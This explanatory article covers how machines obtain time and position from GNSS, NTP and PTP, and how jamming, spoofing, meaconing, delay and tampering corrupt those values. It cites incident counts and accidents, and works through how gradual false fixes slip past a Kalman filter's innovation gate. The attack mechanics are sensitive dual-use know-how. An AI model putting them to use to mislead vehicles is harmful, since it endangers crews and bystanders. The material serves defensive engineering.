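# Integrity of Time and Position Data in AI Systems

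## Where machines get time and position, and what integrity means

Integrity of time and position data means that nobody has made unauthorized changes to the clock readings and coordinates a machine relies on. Navigators also use the word to mean confidence that they will be warned in time when a position is too wrong to use. Both senses matter for self-driving cars, drones, ships and software agents, because these systems rarely work out the time or their position on their own. Their clocks drift and their motion sensors accumulate error, so they get the values from satellites, time servers or another computer in the same vehicle.

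A reference input is a time or position value that a system treats as fact and uses to interpret its other data. Software uses reference inputs to decide which lane a car is in, or whether a camera image and a radar echo come from the same moment. If a reference input is false, software with no faults can still give a wrong answer.

### Position from satellites

Machines usually get their position from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the American GPS, the European Galileo, the Russian GLONASS or the Chinese BeiDou. *Resilience and Validation of GNSS PNT Solutions* (Humphreys, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes GNSS as the only positioning system that offers metre-level accuracy in absolute coordinates, anywhere on the globe and in any weather. It also calls GNSS fragile, because buildings block and reflect the signals and an attacker can jam or counterfeit them.

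A GNSS receiver only listens. Each satellite transmits a known code, and the receiver generates a copy of that code and slides it in time until the two match best. The size of the shift is the apparent travel time of the signal, and multiplying it by the speed of light gives a distance. Engineers call this distance a pseudorange. It is "pseudo" because the travel time is the difference between readings of two clocks, one in the satellite and one in the receiver, which do not quite agree. Sanz Subirana, Juan Zornoza and Hernández-Pajares (2011), in *GNSS Basic Observables*, give the full equation, here in slightly simplified notation:

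R = ρ + c(dtᵣ − dtₛ) + T + I + (Kᵣ − Kₛ) + M + ε

R is the measured pseudorange, ρ is the true distance between the satellite and receiver antennas, and c is the speed of light. dtᵣ and dtₛ are the offsets of the receiver and satellite clocks from system time. T and I are the delays, in metres, added by the lower atmosphere and by the electrically charged ionosphere above it. Kᵣ and Kₛ are delays inside the receiver and satellite equipment, M is the error from reflected signals (multipath), and ε is receiver noise.

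The receiver can estimate several of these terms. Satellites carry atomic clocks, and they broadcast corrections for those clocks, together with their own orbits, in a data stream called the navigation message. The receiver's clock is the troublesome one. It is normally a cheap quartz oscillator, and Raquet (2012) identifies its offset as the dominant clock error in the measurement. Small offsets matter because the equation multiplies them by c:

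0.000001 s × 299,792,458 m/s ≈ 300 m

So a receiver whose clock is one microsecond out will measure every satellite as 300 metres too near or too far.

The way round this is to treat the clock error as one more unknown. Once the receiver has applied the corrections it has, each satellite i, at a known position (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), supplies one equation:

Rᵢ = √[(xᵢ − x)² + (yᵢ − y)² + (zᵢ − z)²] + c·dtᵣ

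The receiver has to solve for four unknowns, its coordinates x, y and z and its clock error dtᵣ, so it needs ranges to at least four satellites. It starts from a rough guess, finds the small correction that best fits all the ranges, and repeats until the answer settles. Penn State's *The Navigation Solution* explains that observations from a single moment, a second or less, are enough to do this. That is why a moving vehicle can plot its track and why a quartz clock is good enough for the receiver.

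The same calculation also gives the time. The receiver can use dtᵣ to correct its own clock to well under a microsecond, and many telephone networks and power grids use GNSS receivers purely as clocks. A delay that affects all the signals equally looks exactly like an error in the receiver's clock, so the solution assigns all of it to dtᵣ, which makes the time wrong but leaves the position correct. Delays that differ between signals also shift the position.

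GPS is accurate when its signals are genuine. In *Assuring PNT*, Parkinson (2025) reports that unaided GPS in the United States had a horizontal accuracy of 3.52 metres at the 95th percentile in 2024, a distance light covers in about twelve nanoseconds. Bradford Parkinson, who led the early development of GPS, writes that users can count on their position and time only if they have "clear and truthful" ranging to four or more satellites.

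Some vehicles need more accuracy than that. Humphreys and colleagues cite a requirement for automated cars of 20 centimetres sideways on freeways and 10 centimetres on local streets, in 95% of cases. A receiver can reach this accuracy by measuring the phase of the radio wave that carries the code. Phase measurements are typically a hundred times more precise than code measurements, but the number of whole wavelengths between satellite and receiver is unknown and changes arbitrarily whenever the receiver loses the signal. Comparing the measurements with those of a fixed station nearby removes most of the remaining errors and brings the position to within centimetres, but the vehicle then depends on data from the station as well as from the satellites.

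The pseudorange equation does not test where a signal came from. The receiver looks for a matching code, so any transmitter that sends the right code with plausible timing will give it a pseudorange. The US government publishes the codes in the interface specifications for civil GPS signals so that anyone can build a receiver, and a counterfeiter can read the same documents.

A counterfeiter also needs little power, because real GPS signals are very weak when they reach the ground. According to Penn State's *The Legacy Signals and Power Spectral Density Diagrams*, the basic civil signal arrives at a minimum of about −160 decibel-watts (10⁻¹⁶ watts), which is below the natural background noise. A slide deck from the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) compares picking it up to seeing a light bulb from 23,000 kilometres away. According to the same deck, the signal from an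 ordinary mobile phone one kilometre away is more than a million times stronger.

Cryptography can close part of this gap. Galileo's digital signature on its navigation data became an operational service on 24 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* (2025). For civil GPS, the US aviation regulator was still helping to develop a technical approach and plan in April 2026, according to an FAA briefing (2026).

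### Time over a network

Most computers have no satellite receiver. They keep time with a quartz oscillator and correct it against a server's clock, usually through the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The protocol's specification, *Network Time Protocol Version 4* (Mills, Martin and colleagues, 2010), assumes that a computer clock may drift by 15 parts per million, or about 1.3 seconds a day, once it loses its servers.

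NTP arranges servers in levels called strata. A server at stratum one takes its time from a reference clock, such as a GPS or Galileo receiver. Servers at stratum two ask those at stratum one, and so on down to the ordinary client. Each query produces four timestamps. The client notes the time T1 when its request leaves, the server notes T2 when the request arrives and T3 when the reply departs, and the client notes T4 when the reply comes in. From these the client computes how far the server's clock is ahead of its own, and how long the packets spent travelling:

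offset = ½[(T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)]

delay = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2)

The offset formula is correct only if the request and the reply take the same time to travel. If the true offset is θ, the request takes time a and the reply takes time b, then T2 − T1 equals θ + a and T3 − T4 equals θ − b. The formula therefore gives θ + (a − b)/2, which is wrong by half the difference between the two travel times. If the request takes 50 milliseconds and the reply takes 10, the client sets its clock 20 milliseconds fast. This error can't be detected from the four timestamps, because they determine only the sum of a and b.

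That sum still limits the error to half the round-trip delay, because neither trip can take less than zero time. *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, applies this limit to the usual client setting, which rejects any server whose total round trip back to the reference clock exceeds one second. The worst error is then half a second, and encryption does not reduce it, because delaying a packet does not change its contents. Half a second may be tolerable for a database, but a car at motorway speed travels about 15 metres in that time.

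NTP also guards against bad servers. A client with several sources compares them, discards those whose time is inconsistent with the rest (Mills and colleagues call them "falsetickers") and averages the best of the others. This works as long as the sources fail independently. If they all get their time from GPS receivers that accept the same false signal, they will agree on the wrong time. RNT Foundation's *PNT Terms & Definitions* (2025), a glossary from a group that campaigns for resilient navigation and timing, calls this a common mode failure, in which sources that appear independent share a hidden dependence.

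Computers in vehicles and industrial plants have to agree on the time more closely than NTP normally allows, so engineers use the Precision Time Protocol (PTP, or IEEE 1588) and its variants. PTP keeps computers on a local network within a microsecond of each other, according to *PTP Background and Overview* (Laird, 2012). A master clock sends a message at t1, which the follower clock receives at t2. The follower sends a request back at t3, which the master receives at t4, and the master then sends the follower t1 and t4. The follower's error is ½[(t2 − t1) − (t4 − t3)]. NTP uses the same calculation, which assumes that messages take equally long in both directions.

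*Why is IEEE 1588 so accurate?* (Arnold, 2013) attributes the gain in precision to hardware. The network port itself records when a packet passes, so the unpredictable time the packet spends waiting in the operating system does not affect the timestamp. The remaining error is harder to remove. A 2023 working document of the IEEE 802 standards committee, which aims for one-microsecond accuracy across a hundred network hops, traces most of the significant error to imprecise timestamps, clock drift and unequal path delays. Engineers can measure and correct for a constant difference in delay along a cable run, but not one that appears later without their knowledge.

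### What uses these values

In an automated vehicle, GNSS data goes first to localisation, the software that estimates where the vehicle is. This software usually combines GNSS with wheel and motion sensors, and it may also match what the cameras and laser scanners detect against a high-definition map, a detailed record of lanes, kerbs and signs from earlier surveys. It uses its position estimate to choose which part of the map to load, and matching can then refine that estimate. Humphreys and colleagues point out that heavy rain, fog or snow can make matching unavailable, while precise GNSS works in any weather. Route planning uses the resulting position, as do vehicles that exchange positions to avoid each other.

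Machines also use time in less visible ways. A car combines images, radar echoes and laser scans using timestamps, the time labels each device attaches to its measurements. At 30 metres per second, a ten-millisecond mismatch between two sensors shifts an object's apparent position by 30 centimetres. Investigators use timestamps to put logged events in order. A program opening a secure connection uses its own clock to check whether the other side's certificate has expired.

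Rules and records also depend on time and position data. A geofence is a map boundary that triggers a rule, such as a ban on drones near an airport. Whether the rule applies depends on the position given by the drone's receiver. Lorries in the European Union carry a smart tachograph, which logs drivers' hours and uses positions from satellite navigation. A software agent that books travel or runs scheduled jobs typically reads the date from the operating system and the location from a device or network service. Both may reach the agent's language model as a line of plain text.

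### Ground truth and training labels

Engineers often call such a reference ground truth. The term describes how a value is used and does not guarantee its quality. US Space Policy Directive 7 (White House, 2021) similarly defines a positioning, navigation and timing service as any system that "provides a reference" for calculating coordinates, time or frequency. Software checks other data against the reference but seldom has a better source for checking the reference itself.

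In machine learning, ground truth more often means the labels used to train or test a model, such as the boxes that annotators draw around pedestrians in photographs. The distinction matters because the two kinds of error take effect at different times. A wrong label changes the model's parameters during training, so every copy of the model has the error. A false reference input, such as the wrong time from a clock, affects a finished model in use, even if its parameters are excellent, and retraining on cleaner labels will not correct it. The two meanings overlap when a team uses the track from a high-grade GNSS receiver as the labels for a localisation model, because any falsification in the track then enters the training set.

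### Accuracy, availability, integrity, authenticity and freshness

Suppose a delivery van travelling at 25 metres per second reports its position to a dispatching program. The van's receiver computes a position that is off by three metres, and the van signs and sends the message. A congested link delays the message by ten seconds.

The fix is authentic because it comes from the van it names as its source. It has integrity in the security sense because nobody has altered it. It is also accurate if the program reads it as the van's position at the time in the timestamp. Accuracy is how closely an estimate matches the true value at a given time, and the RNT Foundation adds that an accuracy figure is meaningless without a stated uncertainty. But the fix is no longer fresh. If the program uses it as the van's current position, that position will be wrong by about 250 metres, and checking the signature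 will not reveal the error.

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines fresh data as recently generated and not replayed from an earlier interaction. The van's message meets only the second condition. How recent the data must be depends on its use. A ten-second delay makes no difference for a parked van but makes the fix unusable for steering. As a simple check against replay, an NTP client includes a timestamp in its request, which the server must copy into its reply. The client discards any reply in which the copied value does not match.

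Availability means whether the data are there at all, and the two professions define it differently. In navigation, the RNT Foundation's glossary defines it as the percentage of time for which a service is usable, so a single ten-second gap in a day lowers it by about a hundredth of a percentage point. In security, the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, defines it as being accessible and usable on demand by an authorised party. By that definition, availability failed for the ten seconds when the dispatcher asked for a position and could not get one.

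A forged fix can also be accurate without being authentic. For instance, an attacker may begin by imitating the true signals closely and only later pull the position away. A program that compares the reported position with a landmark before the position shifts would not detect the forgery. The RNT Foundation allows for this case in its definition of a compromised source, noting that "untrustworthy does not always mean the current solution is incorrect".

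Integrity causes the most confusion because security and navigation specialists use the word differently. In security, data have integrity if nobody has changed them without authority. In navigation, the RNT Foundation defines integrity as the trust that users can place in the correctness of the information, including the system's ability to warn them in time when they should not use it. Navigators quantify that trust with a protection level, a computed bound that the position error should exceed only with a stated small probability. Network engineers use the word in a weaker sense. When Mills and colleagues write that NTP has data integrity, they mean that it uses checksums, which catch accidental damage in transit. Anyone who alters a packet on purpose can recalculate the checksum, and the cryptographic code that would expose the change is optional in NTP.

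A signal can pass a check for integrity in one of the two main senses and still lack it in the other. A satellite with a failing clock transmits its data exactly as its operators intended, so a signature on those data would verify, but the ranges are wrong and navigation integrity is lost unless a warning reaches the user in time. Conversely, a monitor built to catch a single faulty satellite may not detect a set of forged signals whose ranges all agree with one another.

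## The forms of unauthorised alteration and how often they occur

False time or position data can reach a machine in a radio signal or a network message, or someone can introduce it by changing the machine's software or settings. The main forms of interference are jamming, spoofing, replay, delay and tampering inside the machine. They affect different properties of the data and require different access, so a defence against one may give no protection against another.

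| Form | What the attacker does | Property that fails first | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns the signal in noise | Availability | A transmitter within radio range |
| Spoofing | Transmits a counterfeit signal | Authenticity | A transmitter within range that produces the right codes |
| Replay | Presents genuine data later or elsewhere | Freshness | A place to pick up genuine data and a way to send them on |
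| Delay | Holds back genuine messages | Freshness | Control of a link or device on the messages' path |
| Tampering inside the machine | Changes a clock setting, a timestamp or a reported location | Integrity, in the security sense | An account, an app permission or physical access |

In most cases the time or position also becomes inaccurate. Jamming is the exception, because a receiver that has lost its signal should report nothing.

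### Jamming, spoofing and replay

A jammer transmits noise on the satellites' frequencies. It needs little power because the real signals are so weak, and its user doesn't need to know their codes. *Jammertest* (Gerrard, Solend and colleagues, 2026) describes jammers that plug into a car's cigarette-lighter socket. These are sold online, although most countries forbid their use. *Jamming*, from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), reports that small jammers have knocked out entire airports.

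The European Space Agency's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) uses the blue dot on a phone's map to explain how spoofing differs from jamming. Jamming makes the dot turn grey and disappear, while spoofing leaves it blue but in the wrong place. Some spoofing, which Gerrard and colleagues call incoherent, is easy to notice because the receiver suddenly picks up a different set of satellites. In coherent spoofing, the false signals match the real ones so closely that the receiver tracks them as a continuation, with only a slight shift. This requires the attacker to synchronise the transmitter with satellite time.

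Spoofing can falsify time as well as position. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) dates the current wave of aviation spoofing to September 2023, when about 20 aircraft reported trouble over northern Iraq and some of their clocks showed the wrong time. A receiver that has stored false orbit data may keep computing wrong positions after the aircraft leaves the spoofed area, until someone resets it or the data expire.

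Replay of satellite signals, or meaconing, needs no counterfeit. The attacker picks up real signals with an antenna at one place and rebroadcasts them at another. Let a be the position of that antenna, and let D be the extra distance, the same for every signal, that the cables and the rebroadcast add. Any receiver that picks up the rebroadcast then measures, for each satellite i at position sᵢ:

Rᵢ = |sᵢ − a| + D + c·dtᵣ

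The receiver's own position does not appear in this equation, so the receiver computes the position of the attacker's antenna and treats D as part of its clock error. FFI describes the same result, with every receiver in the area reporting the same location. If D is three kilometres, each receiver also sets its clock about ten microseconds slow.

The data in a replayed signal came from the satellites and are unaltered, so a signature on them would still verify. The rebroadcast delays them by only microseconds, which would be harmless for almost any other purpose but matters in satellite navigation because receivers measure the signal's arrival time.

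### Delay and tampering inside the machine

In a delay attack, the genuine message arrives once, but late. NTP and PTP both assume that messages take equally long in each direction, so someone who controls a network switch can make a computer's clock fast by holding its requests, or slow by holding the replies. Encryption does not prevent this. NTP's replay check does not prevent it either, because a delayed reply still contains the value the client is waiting for. The clock error is half the added delay, so two microseconds of extra delay in one direction cause a one-microsecond error, which is the entire error allowance of a PTP network that aims for one-microsecond accuracy.

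Someone can alter time and position data inside the machine without interfering with the signals or messages that carry it. An administrator can set a computer's clock back, and a program can put a false timestamp on a log entry or a camera frame. Android phones have a developer setting that lets one app supply a false location to the others. If the machine signs its data after such a change, the signature will cover the false value and still pass the recipient's check.

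### Loss of signal, storms and consent

Jamming can lead to a wrong position if the equipment falls back on an old one. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025) describes a similar failure in an accident that involved no attacker. In October 2023, a passenger ferry was sailing on autopilot off southern Sweden when one of its two GPS receivers jumped to a date in March 2004. GPS transmits the date as a week number that restarts about every twenty years, and the receiver's outdated software could no longer interpret it. The electronic chart rejected the receiver's data and switched to dead reckoning, which estimated the position from the last known one and the ship's compass and speed log. Once the crew had acknowledged the alarms, the chart display showed the switch only as a small marking in a sidebar.

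The estimate assumed a drift to starboard when the ship was drifting to port. About three hours later the ferry ran aground, continued, and ran aground again eleven minutes later. The chart still showed it on its planned route. The second GPS receiver worked throughout and supplied the ship's Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio transponder that broadcasts a vessel's identity and position, so the rescue centre ashore could tell that the ferry was on a shoal. The master replied that his chart showed 30 metres of water.

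The faulty receiver had failed only in availability, but the position on the chart was neither fresh nor accurate. A jammer could have had the same effect on the chart and would probably have cut off the second receiver too.

A solar storm also causes errors without an attacker, because it disturbs the ionosphere and so changes the signals' travel time. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, a Georgia Institute of Technology study of ship positions, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) put the error from even severe storms at tens of metres. This is not an unauthorised alteration, since the signals are still authentic and nobody has altered their data. But a spoofer could cause an error of the same size. The vehicle needs a warning in either case, though the position alone would not reveal the cause.

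It is less obvious who has the authority to alter a signal that anyone can receive. Every September, Norwegian authorities hold Jammertest, a week of jamming, spoofing and meaconing on the Arctic island of Andøya. Manufacturers, researchers and public agencies bring equipment to test, because most countries allow such transmissions only in exceptional circumstances, mainly military exercises. Gerrard and colleagues, who include the organisers, explain that mountains shield the mainland from the signals. The organisers publish their test plans, and the start and end of each test are announced over a radio channel.

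At the 2024 event, tracking screens showed a rescue helicopter making tight, overlapping turns that it was not flying, according to TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying into the sea* (2026). In another demonstration, the organisers slowly strengthened a spoofing signal for about 40 minutes, until a map display placed the test site in the Norwegian Sea. They also tracked the difference, in nanoseconds, between a clock that relied on the affected signals and a reference clock that took its time by optical fibre from a receiver outside the area. Unlike the targets of a hostile spoofer, the participants had agreed to receive the false signals.

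Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, write that seven ships approaching Long Beach reported GPS outages between 11 p.m. and midnight on 29 January 2026. AIS tracks from at least seven vessels showed sudden jumps, and one container ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots. The disturbance covered more than 100 miles, and aircraft and ground stations also recorded it. All the affected ships reached port safely.

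According to the minutes of the local harbour safety committee, a GPS test was the likely cause. Haley and Goward think it was one scheduled for the Point Mugu Sea Range, though they say they cannot be certain from the data. The jumps could have come from spoofing or from another kind of disruption. The US Coast Guard publishes a schedule of GPS tests, but many mariners may not have read it. If the test was the cause, the government had authorised the interference but the ships' operators had not. A change to the position data a system relies on is unauthorised if the system's own operator did not agree to it.

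An alteration that the operator agrees to can still be unauthorised when other people rely on the data. Raymaker and colleagues describe the oil tanker *Hyperion*, which several governments sanctioned in 2025. Its AIS broadcasts placed it inland near Vladivostok during voyages to China, while other ships on the same route reported normal positions. The researchers conclude that this was probably self-spoofing, in which the ship's GPS works correctly and someone on board falsifies the AIS message. The message still comes from the ship it names, unless the crew is also using another vessel's identity number.

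Self-spoofing deceives people who follow the ship from a distance, such as regulators and commodity traders. Switching AIS off would attract more suspicion, because insurers and ports watch for gaps in transmission as a sign of illicit trade. Raymaker and colleagues estimate that between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels self-spoofed during their study, depending on the strictness of the test.

### Targets and bystanders

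Most aircraft and many ships that receive false signals are not the intended targets. OPSGROUP found no deliberate attack on a particular civilian aircraft. It attributes nearly all the spoofing that affects civil aviation to military units near conflict zones, which use it against drones and guided weapons. In March 2024, an American Airlines captain heard a "pull up!" warning at 32,000 feet over Pakistan, far above any terrain. Tong and Churchill (2024), in *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials*, use the incident to show how signals meant for drones and missiles reach airliners.

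Raymaker and colleagues found dozens of ships near Gaza whose reported positions suddenly moved to Queen Alia airport in Jordan. OPSGROUP had recorded the reported positions of aircraft near Cyprus jumping to the same airport from late August 2024. No ship's officer would believe such a position, which suggests that the spoofers had other targets.

Some interference is aimed at civilian traffic. In August 2024, the Ukrainian navy destroyed a disused oil rig in the Black Sea, saying that Russian forces were using it for spoofing "to endanger civilian navigation". OPSGROUP reported that spoofing in the area then fell significantly. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), the navigation researcher Todd Humphreys says that interference originating far from the front, in places such as Kaliningrad, is more likely to be offensive.

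The false position a bystander receives is often absurd and therefore easy to reject, but an attacker who has chosen a particular vehicle can make the error small and plausible. Available counts mostly cover spillover from conflicts, so they give little indication of how often anyone attempts this more careful attack.

### Counts from aviation

Researchers know most about interference with aircraft and ships because these broadcast their positions to anyone with a suitable receiver. Cars, small drones and software agents have no comparable public record. The main counts of interference therefore concern vehicles with human crews. They do not include delay attacks on computer networks or measure how AI-driven systems respond to false data.

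One widely used figure is 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024. It comes from *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025), a slide deck for a regional meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency. The data are incident reports from IATA, the airlines' trade association, rather than ICAO's own. Of these reports, 25,756 were of jamming and 10,497 were of spoofing. Spoofing reports grew by 375% and jamming reports by 58%.

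The same slides show how much the measured rate depends on the counting method. Over the same 21 months, data recorded automatically on aircraft contained 998,073 losses of GPS signal, or about 80 per 1,000 flights, compared with 0.77 reported events per 1,000. The two rates cover different sets of flights, roughly 12.5 million for the recordings and 47 million for the reports (totals divided by rates). Crews do not report everything, and interference does not cause every signal loss. Signal losses are also a poor measure of spoofing, since a spoofed receiver may never lose its signal.

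OPSGROUP reports an estimate that 41,000 flights experienced spoofing between 15 July and 15 August 2024. The Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the company SkAI Data Services produced the estimate by running algorithms on ADS-B data, the positions that aircraft broadcast. OPSGROUP warns that this method misses some cases and that the true number could be much higher. The researchers could assign only 17,000 of the flights to a region, because in other cases jamming had cut off the aircraft's position before the spoofing began.

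ICAO sent the OPSGROUP report to its member states in December 2024, so readers could easily mistake its figures for official ones. The figures have also changed when cited elsewhere. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the air traffic control industry, cites OPSGROUP for more than 3,000 spoofing and jamming incidents a day in August 2024, whereas OPSGROUP's own key findings give an average of 1,500 spoofed flights a day.

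### Counts from shipping

Raymaker and colleagues searched for spoofing in AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They predicted each ship's next position from its speed and heading, and flagged reports that were more than five kilometres from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or placed the ship on land. They counted an episode only when at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window were implausible. They found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, less than 1% of the vessels in the data.

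The researchers then looked for places where many ships' reported positions had gone wrong together, since a faulty transponder or a dishonest crew affects only one ship. They found 31 such zones and judged that 22 showed strong evidence of spoofing. Thirteen of the 22 match outside evidence, such as earlier reports of spoofing in the Black Sea. For the other nine, including zones in the Baltic and the Gulf of Mexico, the only evidence is the pattern of the false tracks. The zone in the Strait of Hormuz was active more than a year before the 2026 Iran war, when interference spread across the Persian Gulf.

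The number of vessels counted as affected depends heavily on the threshold. On 31 December 2024, ships in the Gulf of Mexico appeared to jump north, south, east and west at the same moment. The strict test counts 13 affected vessels, while a looser one that accepts any single implausible report counts 1,196. A geomagnetic storm that day came too late to be the cause and would have produced far smaller errors. The researchers suggest military testing as one possible explanation. AIS data can't confirm or rule this out, because they contain the position a receiver computed but nothing about the signal it received.

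The strict count is also a lower bound because it excludes errors under five kilometres, episodes shorter than half an hour and attacks on a single ship.

### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

The best-known accident linked to spoofing is the grounding of the container ship *MSC Antonia* near Jeddah in the Red Sea on 10 May 2025. The ship remained aground for more than five weeks. Three days after the grounding, *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) reported that the maritime analysis company Windward thought spoofing was the likely cause. The tracking company Pole Star Global soon agreed, according to *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025). Pole Star called it "GPS jamming" but described fake signals that gave the crew a false position, which is spoofing.

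The ship's AIS track partly supports them. It contains large jumps, one of which placed the vessel some 80 kilometres inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). Raymaker and colleagues also found that the reported position of the bulk carrier *Charmous* jumped onto a false straight track near Port Sudan on 21 January 2025, as did those of at least 11 other ships. The false tracks there matched the latitude of the *MSC Antonia*'s to five decimal places of a degree, or about one metre. Such a match is hard to explain unless the same source was operating on both occasions.

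That is good evidence that the ship received false signals, but weaker evidence that those signals caused the grounding. The crew should have recognised a position 80 kilometres inland as wrong, and they could have checked it against radar. MSC, the shipping company, has not publicly confirmed that spoofing was the cause, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. To establish the cause, an investigator would need to know which position the crew was steering by and what else they looked at. The Swedish investigators could determine this for the *Marco Polo* because they had the ship's data recorder, photographs of its displays and interviews with its crew.

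## How a false position gets through sensor fusion

A ship's officer who doubts a GPS position can compare it with the radar picture. An automated vehicle makes this kind of comparison in software many times a second through sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. A self-driving car typically fuses its GNSS position with acceleration and rotation readings from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), and with a second position found by matching scans from its LiDAR, or laser scanner, to a map.

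Most such software uses a Kalman filter, a method that weights each new measurement by its uncertainty. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won et al., 2020) found it in 14 of the 18 papers on fusion-based localisation that leading robotics conferences published in 2018 and 2019. These filters usually correct a false GPS position within a second or so. But when the filter's position estimate is already uncertain, the same false position can shift it by metres.

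### The Kalman filter and its gate

The filter stores an estimate of the vehicle's position, velocity and orientation, together with a figure for how uncertain that estimate is. In one dimension, such as a car's sideways position on the road, the estimate is a single number x and its uncertainty is a variance P, the expected squared error. A variance of 0.01 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 metres. The filter then repeats four steps:

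1. Predict. The filter moves x forward using the IMU's readings and increases P, because those readings contain errors of their own.
2. Compare. When a position fix z arrives, the filter subtracts its prediction. The difference, z − x, is the innovation.
3. Weight. The filter computes the gain, K = P/(P + R), where R is the variance of the fix.
4. Correct. The filter adds K(z − x) to its estimate and reduces P to (1 − K)P.

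The gain K lies between 0 and 1. If P is much smaller than R, K is close to 0 and the fix barely changes the estimate. If P is much larger, K is close to 1 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the fix. Real filters use matrices instead of single numbers, but the logic is the same.

Before correcting their estimates, most filters apply an innovation gate, which rejects a fix that lies too far from the prediction. If P and R are right, genuine innovations have a standard deviation of √(P + R). A three-sigma gate rejects any fix more than three standard deviations from the prediction, which would remove about 0.3% of genuine fixes if errors are normally distributed. Shen and colleagues describe a stricter and very common version, the chi-squared test, which rejects a fix if (z − x)²/(P + R) exceeds 3.841. In one dimension, the limit is 1.96 standard deviations, which removes about 5%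 of genuine fixes.

None of these formulas contains the true position. R usually comes from the sensor that supplied the fix, and P comes from the filter's own running calculation.

### The same false fix at two levels of uncertainty

Suppose the filter's position estimate is correct when a spoofer supplies a fix 0.5 metres to one side of the truth, and that the measurement variance R is 0.04 square metres. If the estimate's variance P is 0.01 square metres, the gain is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 and the three-sigma gate is 3√0.05 ≈ 0.67 metres. The false fix passes the gate and moves the estimate by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 metres. If P has grown to 0.16, the same fix moves the estimate four times as far.

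| | P = 0.01 m² | P = 0.16 m² |
|---|---|---|
| Gain K | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Three-sigma gate | 0.67 m | 1.34 m |
| Movement caused by the 0.5 m offset | 0.1 m | 0.4 m |
| Largest movement one accepted fix can cause | 0.13 m | 1.07 m |

The last row multiplies the gain by the width of the gate. Raising P increases both, so the furthest a single false fix can move the position estimate rises eightfold.

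The stricter chi-squared test would reject the false fix in the first case, where the test statistic is 0.25/0.05 = 5, but accept it in the second, where it is 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. Tightening the gate is therefore less effective when the filter is more uncertain.

Engineers want this behaviour when the data is correct. A car that leaves a tunnel after a minute of dead reckoning should accept a large correction from GPS. But the fourth step lowers P after every accepted fix, even if the fix is false. In the second case, P falls from 0.16 to 0.032, so the filter reports less uncertainty just after a false fix has moved its position estimate 0.4 metres from the true position.

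### The argument that fusion defeats spoofing

Shen and colleagues note a general belief that fusion can defeat GPS spoofing in practice. The case for it rests on three premises:

1. The sources fail independently, so someone who falsifies GPS leaves the LiDAR and the IMU intact.
2. The honest sources outweigh the false one in the combined estimate.
3. A false position large enough to matter will look like an outlier, and the gate will reject it.

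If all three premises hold, the gate stops large errors and the uncompromised sources soon correct small ones. Each premise is often true, but an attacker only needs them to fail for a short time.

It is reasonable to assume that accidental failures of GPS and LiDAR map matching are independent, but an attacker can keep the false GPS signal on until the LiDAR position becomes unreliable. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents a way to spoof LiDAR-based localisation too, along with a defence that compares the LiDAR position with inertial sensing. In experiments, the defence detected the resulting errors with over 90% accuracy. However, an IMU's own position error grows with time, so it can't show which is wrong when GPS and LiDAR disagree for long.

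Whether the honest sources dominate depends on their stated uncertainties more than on their number. A receiver may report the same R for a spoofed fix as for a genuine one, and Shen and colleagues assume that it does. The LiDAR's influence depends on its own variance, here called R_L. If a false fix has just moved the estimate and left the filter with variance P, then n correct LiDAR fixes reduce the error to this fraction of its size:

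R_L/(R_L + nP)

The formula ignores the small growth in P between fixes. The system that Shen and colleagues tested receives five LiDAR fixes for each GPS fix. In the low-uncertainty case above, the false fix leaves an error of 0.1 metres and P at 0.008. If R_L is 0.01, five LiDAR fixes cut the error to 0.02 metres before the next false fix arrives. In the high-uncertainty case, the error is 0.4 metres and P is 0.032. If bad weather has raised R_L to 0.25, five LiDAR fixes cut the error only to 0.24 metres, and the next false fix adds to it.

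The third premise fails because the gate measures distance from the prediction, which may already be wrong. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) shows that the size of the innovation depends on the filter's existing error and the disturbance in the GNSS fix. The two can partly cancel. If earlier false fixes have pulled the estimate 0.4 metres to the left, a new fix 0.9 metres to the left gives an innovation of only 0.5 metres. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) describes the outcome as a trajectory that stays plausible from moment to moment, while the distance covered according to GNSS gradually diverges from the motion the onboard sensors measure.

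Engineers can't solve this by making the gate very narrow. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey, reports an experiment in which innovations reliably revealed strong spoofing on three phones. The innovations also rose when the phones received weak signals or many reflected ones, so a narrower gate would have caused false alarms on ordinary city streets.

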